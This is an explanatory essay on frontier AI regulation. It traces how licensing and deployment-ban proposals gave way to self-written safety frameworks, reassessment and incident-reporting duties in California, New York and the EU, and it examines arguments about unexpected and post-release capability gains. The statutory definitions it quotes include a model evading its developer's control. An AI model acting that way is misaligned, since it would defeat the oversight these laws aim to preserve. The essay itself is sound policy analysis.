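# From licensing to continuing duties in frontier AI law: disclosure, reassessment and incident reporting

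## What a licence is, and what else the law can require of AI developers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They worry lawmakers because a model that can write software and explain biology might also help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack on its own, or escape its developer's control. Many proposals from 2023 and 2024 would have required developers to get official permission before releasing a model, or barred them from releasing one that was too dangerous. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that rely mainly on developers documenting their own safety practices, repeating risk assessments over a model's life, and reporting to the authorities when something goes wrong.

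The two approaches can be hard to tell apart. A rule that only requires a company to file documents can be worded like a licensing rule, and a company's own promise can be legally binding.

### What makes a rule a licence

An AI licence would be permission from a public authority that a company must have before it may train or release a model. Licensing requires a standard, an authority that decides whether the applicant meets it, and a power to refuse or withdraw permission. Drug approval in the United States is a familiar example. A company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The company has to show, usually through clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The agency's own reviewers assess the evidence, and the agency can refuse approval, or withdraw it years later if the drug proves harmful.

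Under a licensing system, doubt counts against the applicant. If a drug's trials provide too little evidence or the reviewers are slow, the drug stays off the market. Under weaker forms of regulation, a developer can release a model once it has met the requirements, and an official who has doubts must find some way to intervene.

To license AI models, a government would first have to write the equivalent standard and hire people able to apply it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could in practice run four kinds of AI regulation: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Stanford HAI's policy brief on that work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, argues that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria for judging models before release, which would take months or years to establish. It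 also warns that licensing might burden smaller developers most, hinder useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies. The objection about time seems weaker than the one about market power, since a long lead time is equally a reason to start early. But the brief also concedes that many of the same worries apply to registration, disclosure and auditing, so they do not settle the choice between instruments.

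The US federal government has shown no interest in licensing. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and expressly stated that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

### The three instruments and their legal status

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a binding statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

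New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is also a statute. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the legislature passed it in June 2025, that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, whose text appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one, much of it word for word the same as California's law. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027.

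Both US laws apply to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. This measure, called training compute, counts the operations used to adjust a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which makes it a convenient legal test, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

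Both laws target "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes many other things people fear from AI, such as mass unemployment or a flood of propaganda.

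The European instrument is a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission calls the code an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance with the Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the stronger claim that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply. The Commission does not promise that much, and its wording is the safer guide.

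Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced that it would not sign, so it must satisfy the Act by other means. The safety and security chapter deals with dangerous capabilities and covers models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. CSET gives the threshold for these models as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that its enforcement powers include recalling a model. This is something like half of a licensing system, because officials can take a model off the market but developers don't need their permission to put it there.

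### From a ban on release to an incident report

A deployment ban comes closest to a licence. It makes it unlawful to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, but the developer needs nobody's permission. The developer judges the risk before release, and a court may judge it again afterwards if the state sues. Much product-safety law works this way. A manufacturer can sell a ladder without asking anyone, but is liable if the ladder is dangerous. The original RAISE Act banned the deployment of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Its penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, which compares the two states' bills. The rewritten Act has no such ban.

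Registration resembles a licence more in wording than in effect. Under the RAISE Act as it now stands, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names and addresses, its main owners and its contact people. Officials do not assess the model, and the Act gives them no ground for refusing to register a company because its model is dangerous. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change. If it fails to file, or files false information, it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, on top of the Act's other penalties. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and that a spokeswoman would not give details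 of how the state would pursue companies that do not register. Registration does very little to check safety, and it ranks this high on the scale only because operating without it is unlawful.

All three regimes rely mainly on a developer's binding commitment to its own release rules. The developer writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks, and the authorities can act against it for breaking its own rules. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" such a framework. If the developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Signatories of the EU code undertake to proceed with development and deployment only when they have determined that the systemic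 risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, they must take corrective action, such as stronger safeguards, limits on use or withdrawal from the market.

There is still a decision before release, then, but the developer makes it. It is as if a drug company chose its own safety standard and the regulator could punish it only for missing that standard. The EU code narrows the developer's freedom somewhat. CSET points out that signatories must fix measurable risk tiers in advance, so they cannot quietly raise their tolerance just before a launch, but they still choose how much risk to tolerate. SB 53 leaves more open. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds and how it reviews its assessments when deciding to deploy, but the statute sets no threshold of its own. One drawback is that a developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

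An outside audit adds an independent check on all this. The auditor examines, typically once a year, whether the developer has done what its framework commits it to, and reports the findings. The auditor has no veto, so someone else must decide what to do about a bad report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require audits, only that large developers describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent compliance audits to duties that otherwise look much like California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

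A disclosure duty leaves readers to judge what the developer reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must summarise the findings of their catastrophic risk assessments in it. Developers can be penalised for a missing or materially misleading report, but a developer that honestly reports an alarming test result has met this duty in full. Any pressure to hold the model back has to come from the developer's framework, its customers, the press or legislators. The EU's nearest counterpart, the Model Report, is a fuller account of a model's risks and safeguards, but it goes to the Commission's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

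Incident reporting starts last, after something has gone wrong. The developer decides whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident and, if it does, reports it to an agency within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The agency reviews the report and may pass it to other parts of government. Neither state's statute lets the agency order the model off the market.

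Several of these obligations are continuing duties, which apply throughout a model's life, whereas a deployment ban applies at the moment of release. Large developers must review their frameworks every year, issue a new transparency report when they substantially modify a model, and, in the two US states, regularly send officials summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. Legislators could have required both a licence and continuing duties from AI developers, just as drug companies need approval before selling a drug and must then report side effects for as long as it is on sale.

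### How a model can change after its developer has tested it

The case for duties of this kind is based on the fact that a model's abilities can grow after its initial large training run. Post-training is the further training that follows that run. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Both US laws count the compute used in post-training towards their threshold of 10^26 operations.

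Scaffolding is software around a model, such as search tools, a memory, or a loop that lets it work through a long task step by step. It can turn a model that answers questions into one that carries out projects, without changing the model's weights. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses when it answers, rather than during training. With more of it, a model can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. A count of training operations includes neither scaffolding nor inference compute, although the EU code lists inference compute among the things that may trigger a fresh round of light testing. A related problem for testers is elicitation, the effort they put into bringing out the most a model can do. If they put in too little, they can miss an ability that a determined user will later find.

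Three questions remain about the turn away from licensing. The first is what legislators replaced, and how much pre-release control remains under another name. The second is why they replaced it. They may have come to believe that dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly, or they may have had reasons of politics, cost and practicality that had little to do with surprise. The third is whether continuing duties suit the argument from surprise. That argument began as a warning that larger training runs would produce abilities nobody had predicted, and it now includes the claim that a model can acquire such abilities after it has passed its tests.

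## Why unexpected capabilities were thought to call for regulation

Before training a large language model, a developer can forecast quite accurately how well it will predict the next word in a text, but not nearly as well whether it will be able to add three-digit numbers. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) drew attention to this mismatch and the trouble it might cause in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*.

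A model's prediction error, called its loss, falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, but particular skills do not always improve smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave an example from GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. They compared predicting loss and particular skills to forecasting the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day.

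*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined "emergent" abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them simply by extending the smaller models' results. In one of its examples, GPT-3's developers had misjudged their own model. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was to blame, and suggested trying a different design. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same basic type, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance.

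### From unexpected abilities to a possible licence

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, built a case for legislation partly on these findings. The paper had 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, not all of whom endorsed every claim in it. Its reasoning, together with Ganguli and colleagues' point about incentives, gives the original surprise argument:

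1. Developers will go on training larger models, because general performance improves predictably with scale.
2. A larger model may have abilities that its developer did not foresee and will not notice without intensive testing.
3. Some of those abilities could be very dangerous, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.
4. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse, and if the weights are public or stolen, nobody can call them back.
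5. So each new frontier model should go through testing for dangerous abilities before release, and the developer should hold it back if the results are bad enough.

The conclusion does not settle who does the testing or who decides. Anderljung and colleagues' case for legislation also depended on their view that self-regulation was a useful start but unlikely to be enough. They proposed that governments help develop safety standards, require developers to disclose information, and enforce the standards, which could be done through fines from a supervisory authority or through licensing.

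They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they did not recommend it for the models of 2023. They considered a licence to deploy a model widely, and also a licence to develop one, since thieves could steal a model before its release and a company could do harm by using it internally. They also worried that licensing might concentrate power in the companies that held licences. The fear of unexpected capabilities was therefore only part of their case for licensing, and a reader could accept every premise above and still think that standards backed by fines were enough.

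### The dispute over emergence

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) soon challenged the second premise in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. A score that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can stay close to zero while a model steadily improves, then rise sharply.

The addition example shows how this could happen. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer has three digits and that a model has the same, independent chance of getting each digit right. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then the cube of its chance on a single digit. Whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to single-digit scores of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The single-digit scores look much more like gradual learning.

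Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six tasks where small models seemed to make no progress, they measured the models' loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even among the small models. But they could not tell from this at what size the ordinary scores would start to rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, similarly told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer's paper did not explain how to predict which scores would jump, or when.

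Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. People care whether a self-driving car crashes, and a near miss counts as a success. They added that forecasters rarely know in advance which smoother measure to watch. For example, a model's wrong answer to a sum could be scored by how numerically close it is or by the number of mistakes in the working, and the two measures could give different forecasts.

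The safety argument requires only that developers cannot predict when a model will gain a dangerous capability, even if the underlying improvement is gradual. A later paper led by Schaeffer, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), starts from the fact that researchers can predict loss well but have had much less success predicting specific abilities.

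Researchers still disagree about whether capabilities emerge suddenly. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) largely agrees with the sceptics, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the question as contested. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) credits Michaud and colleagues with a possible compromise, in which a model may learn many small skills abruptly, one after another, while the average across those skills rises smoothly. All the jumps in Wei and colleagues' table occurred in models trained with at most 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of the threshold in the American laws, so they are weak evidence about what a new frontier model will do.

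### How a model can gain abilities after testing

The revised surprise argument concerns what happens to a model once its initial training is over. Suppose its ability at some task depends on four things:

C = f(W, P, S, I)

Here W is the weights as the initial training run left them, P is post-training, S is scaffolding and I is inference compute. A tester tries some combinations of P, S and I and records the best result. Users may later find a combination that the tester did not try. If T is the set of combinations in the test, and A is the larger set that users will eventually have, then:

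the maximum of f over T ≤ the maximum of f over A

The best result in a sound test is therefore a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. (An unsound test can overstate an ability, for instance if the model saw the answers in training.) People may later get more from the model because the testers overlooked an existing method, which is a failure of elicitation, or because somebody invented a better method afterwards. More thorough testing before release helps with the first problem but cannot remove the second.

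Anderljung and colleagues had already warned that fine-tuning, new prompts and new tools could improve a model after its release, but they had no way to compare the size of these gains.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses published results for models with some improvement, such as access to a calculator, to estimate how much training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved model's score. Dividing that estimate by the compute actually used to train the improved model gives the "compute-equivalent gain". If a model with a calculator performs as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

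Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer, against the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and search engine (Toolformer) | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
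| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and having a trained checker pick the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Running a model as an agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Over 67 on hard maths; about 5 on easier science and maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

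These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose tests on which it does well. The measure is also unreliable when extra training hardly helps with a task, because even a modest improvement then looks equivalent to a vast amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from the training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, at over 3,900 on human preference ratings, yet that training brought no improvement on many standard language tests. Many gains are also narrow; a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. The gains from several techniques can't simply be multiplied together, because the returns probably diminish.

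Still, it is hard to dismiss the general finding that cheap additions to a model could improve its performance on some tasks as much as ten or more times the training compute would. Developers have since built some of these additions into their products. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, covers a newer class of reasoning models that combine large-scale reinforcement learning with search at the time of answering. Tests before release now capture gains that users might have had to add themselves in 2023.

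### GPT-6 Astra and the puzzle games

A test can still miss much of what a model can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The results came from different harnesses, the scaffolding that connects a model to a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

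The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, but that does not explain the gap, because at the maximum setting Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness, where the score rose from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum, although it was unexpectedly higher than the low-setting score, at 35.2%, with no reasoning at all. In the Provider Adapter, the score was at least 96.7% at every setting. The effect of inference compute therefore depends on the scaffolding, and a tester who varies only one of them may miss the best combination. At the maximum setting, the Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run.

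This is good evidence that testing a model with only one harness can miss much of what it can do, but not that Astra gained an ability after its release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the relevant settings in July. They raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and OpenAI already used them in its own products. In the terms of the formula, the lower scores left out scaffolding that ordinary customers already had. OpenAI had an obvious interest in better scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

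The gap between harnesses also does not measure progress from one model to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that its earlier coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so success at them does not show that a model could carry out a cyberattack.

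A claim from Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent kit, fits the revised argument more closely. The company reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its software, against an official score of 30.16%. If the result is correct, an outside company more than tripled a released model's score without changing its weights. But this is a vendor's claim about its own product and needs independent confirmation on the same games. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup that allowed it to write code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. If a model can build new tools, testers would struggle to list every tool in advance.

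### Several kinds of law would fit

If the revised argument is correct, lawmakers could require developers to test their models again. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a light reassessment of released models about every three months, taking account of new techniques, and another before any large update. If the risk had grown, the developer would tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model. Current American and European rules include parts of this approach.

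Lawmakers could instead demand more caution before release. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures start at a level of ability below the one thought dangerous. They cited Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a warning threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A licensing authority could apply such a buffer just as a developer could.

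Regulators could also intervene even earlier. Anderljung and colleagues suggested limiting how far each new model's training compute could exceed that of the largest model known to be safe. This would make new models less capable to begin with, but it would do little to limit later improvements. Davidson and colleagues stressed that many people who could never afford to train a frontier model can afford to improve one.

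The case for caution before release depends partly on who controls the model afterwards. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, restrict fine-tuning and withdraw access, so it can act on a worrying reassessment. Davidson and colleagues thought that such monitoring might reduce the need for a buffer. If the company has published the weights, a reassessment may reveal a danger that nobody can undo, so the case for caution is much stronger. In both situations, the argument leaves open whether the company or an official should make the decision. That depends on how far lawmakers trust developers to judge their own products, and on whether officials could do it better.

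### Whether steady trends make the gains predictable

A sceptic might reply that new capabilities are less surprising than either argument supposes. Ganguli and colleagues emphasised that general performance improves smoothly with scale, and that larger models tend to do better across many tasks. The effect of extra thinking time also seems fairly predictable, since scores typically level off as it increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. If researchers could also establish how much the known techniques usually add, and where the gains run out, a developer could allow for those gains at the start, for example by judging a new model as though it had used 20 times its actual training compute.

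I would not rely on this for any particular danger.

Average performance across tasks can rise smoothly while a single skill improves suddenly, as Ganguli and colleagues themselves pointed out. A technique that doesn't help small models can also help larger ones. Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. Even specialists can misjudge how AI systems will do on tests they designed. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would continue to need more moves than people to solve the games, but in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

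The reply is stronger as advice about which rule to choose. Governments require car inspections even though brakes wear out predictably, so an expected gain in capability can still justify checking a model again. But if developers can estimate the gain before release, they have less excuse to ignore it in the original decision. Good forecasts would strengthen the case for a safety buffer at least as much as the case for later reassessment.

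## What the earlier proposals demanded and what was removed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a licensing system on 16 May 2023. He told Senator John Kennedy that he would set up an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He also wanted testing requirements before release. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports both the licensing and testing proposals, and PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) adds that the agency might be American or global.

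This was a true licence. The "scale of capabilities" was hard to apply, because an official would have to know what a model could do before deciding whether its development needed a licence. Later laws avoid this problem by measuring training compute instead.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman, published a framework for legislation that September. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) reports that it covered "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. This scope was much broader than that of today's laws, since a small company selling facial recognition might also have needed a licence.

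*Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, called the scheme a duty to register with an independent oversight body. But the framework's own first heading, as CSET lists it, was "Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body", and AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) summarises the regime as requiring risk management and compliance with audits. If the oversight body could refuse to register a company that failed those requirements, the scheme was a licensing regime even if it was described as registration.

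Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. Congress never enacted the framework.

Microsoft's policy blueprint of May 2023 also favoured licences for highly capable foundation models and for the data centres used to build and run them. Congress did not take that up either. Two of these three proposals came from companies that would have been among the first to apply for a licence, which lends some support to the worry that licensing would protect the firms already in the lead.

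### SB 1047, clause by clause

California's legislature passed SB 1047, often remembered as the strict bill that came before SB 53, in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, a year to the day before he signed SB 53. The version sent to him, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models that a developer made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

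The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other comparably severe harms.

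Before training began, the developer needed cybersecurity good enough to resist sophisticated attackers, and the ability to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It also needed a written safety and security protocol, specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The protocol had to describe the conditions for a shutdown and explain how testing would deal with "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, access to tools and integration with other software. The bill that contained the ban therefore already addressed the concern behind the revised surprise argument.

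Before putting the model to use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release it or use it for much beyond training and evaluation. This ban would also have covered the developer's own commercial use of the model.

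Other duties would have continued after release. From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would also have had to review its safeguards every year, send the state attorney general a compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance drafted by another state agency. The regulations would update the compute thresholds and set rules for audits. The Board's members were to include experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said the bill would have created the Board "to oversee the development of these models". The Board is the part of the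 bill that sounds most like a licensing authority, but no clause let it examine or refuse a particular model.

The main penalty was a fine, which the attorney general could seek, of up to 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of compute, the maximum would be $100 million and then $300 million. These fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a harmless breach, such as failing to publish a protocol, the attorney general could seek an injunction but not this fine.

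SB 1047 would have let a developer that met its conditions train and release a model without anyone's permission, so it was not a licensing scheme. The developer's first compliance statement would have been due up to 30 days after the model went into use, which would make no sense if the state had to approve the release. The auditor would have had no veto, and an official who thought a model too dangerous would have had to persuade a judge to intervene.

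The best counterargument is that a court could have issued an injunction ordering a developer to hold back a model. The duties that applied before training also gave the state something to enforce early. But someone in government would still have had to learn of the danger and sue in time.

### What California kept

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. The Assembly committee described it as narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch". SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The version of SB 53 before the committee in July would instead have required developers to publish their reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), does not require that explanation, only summaries of the risk assessments and their results.

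The committee tried to bring back parts of SB 1047 in weaker form. It proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model, but did not propose requiring them to have that ability. It also proposed that annual audits begin in 2030, once there were enough AI auditors. Neither proposal is among the duties in the law Newsom signed.

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 | Result |
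|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | No release or ordinary use if the risk is unreasonable | None | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down before training starts | No such duty | Dropped |
| Written safety rules | In place before training; must meet a standard of reasonable care | Published framework; developer sets its own thresholds and must follow it | Weakened |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Public summaries of assessments and results | Weakened |
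| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, for a narrower set of events | Weakened |
| Updating the thresholds | Agency regulations, approved by the Board | Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature | Weakened |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | None | Dropped |
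| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes | Kept |

SB 53's $1 million fine is tiny compared with 10% of the cost of a frontier model, but California can now seek it when a developer fails to publish a required document, even if nobody has been hurt. This makes SB 53 somewhat stronger than SB 1047 on missing documents, though it is weaker on disasters. SB 53 also added duties that SB 1047 lacked, including a transparency report for each new model and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

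### The RAISE Act that New York passed

New York went further than California when its governor signed a deployment ban into law. Accounts differ on whether the original Act also required annual independent audits and protected employees who raised safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison of the original and amended versions, reports that it did both and that the 2026 amendment removed these provisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places them in earlier drafts.

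The bill's printings show that MultiState is right. The version introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contained an annual audit and a section on employees. The later printing, S6953-B, published under the same title and also dated 2025, has neither. The 2026 amendment identifies the article it repeals by that number, which shows that S6953-B is the version that became law.

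Cooley seems to have confused the March version of the bill with S6953-B. It gives the original law's penalties correctly, but it also says that the law covered a developer only if it had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model, a test that appears in the March version and not in S6953-B. The legislature dropped the audit before it passed the bill, so the governor's amendment did not remove it.

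The penalties also changed between the printings. Under the March version, the attorney general could seek up to 5% of the developer's total compute cost for training its frontier models, and up to 15% for later violations. S6953-B replaced these percentages with flat limits of $10 million and $30 million. For any developer that had spent more than $200 million on that compute, the "higher penalties" of the original Act were already a reduction from the March limits.

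The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, if they cost more than $5 million in compute. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

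Before deploying a model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep records detailed enough for its tests to be repeated, and put appropriate safeguards in place. The tests had to consider whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it, combining it with other software or running it with more computing power. The Act, too, therefore listed the main ways a model can gain abilities after its initial training. Unlike SB 1047, it imposed no duties before training and required no shutdown capability.

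The Act barred a large developer from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This wording did not make the developer's opinion final, so a company that sincerely but wrongly thought its model was safe could still have broken the law. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* nevertheless described the provision as a ban on releasing a model that the developer itself determines to be too risky. Like SB 1047, the Act did not require an official's consent before release.

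Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. She and Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, then reached a compromise. The table compares the Act as passed with the amended version.

| Clause | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deployment | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | None | Dropped |
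| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Developer describes its own safeguards and must follow its framework | Weakened |
| Testing for later changes | Must cover modification, added software and extra computing power | Developer describes its risk thresholds and how it assesses them | Weakened |
| Repeatable test records | Kept while the model is deployed, plus five years | None | Dropped |
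| Yearly review of safety rules | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, for a narrower set of events | Deadline kept, scope weakened |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million of compute | Covered only if they pass 10^26 operations themselves | Weakened |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
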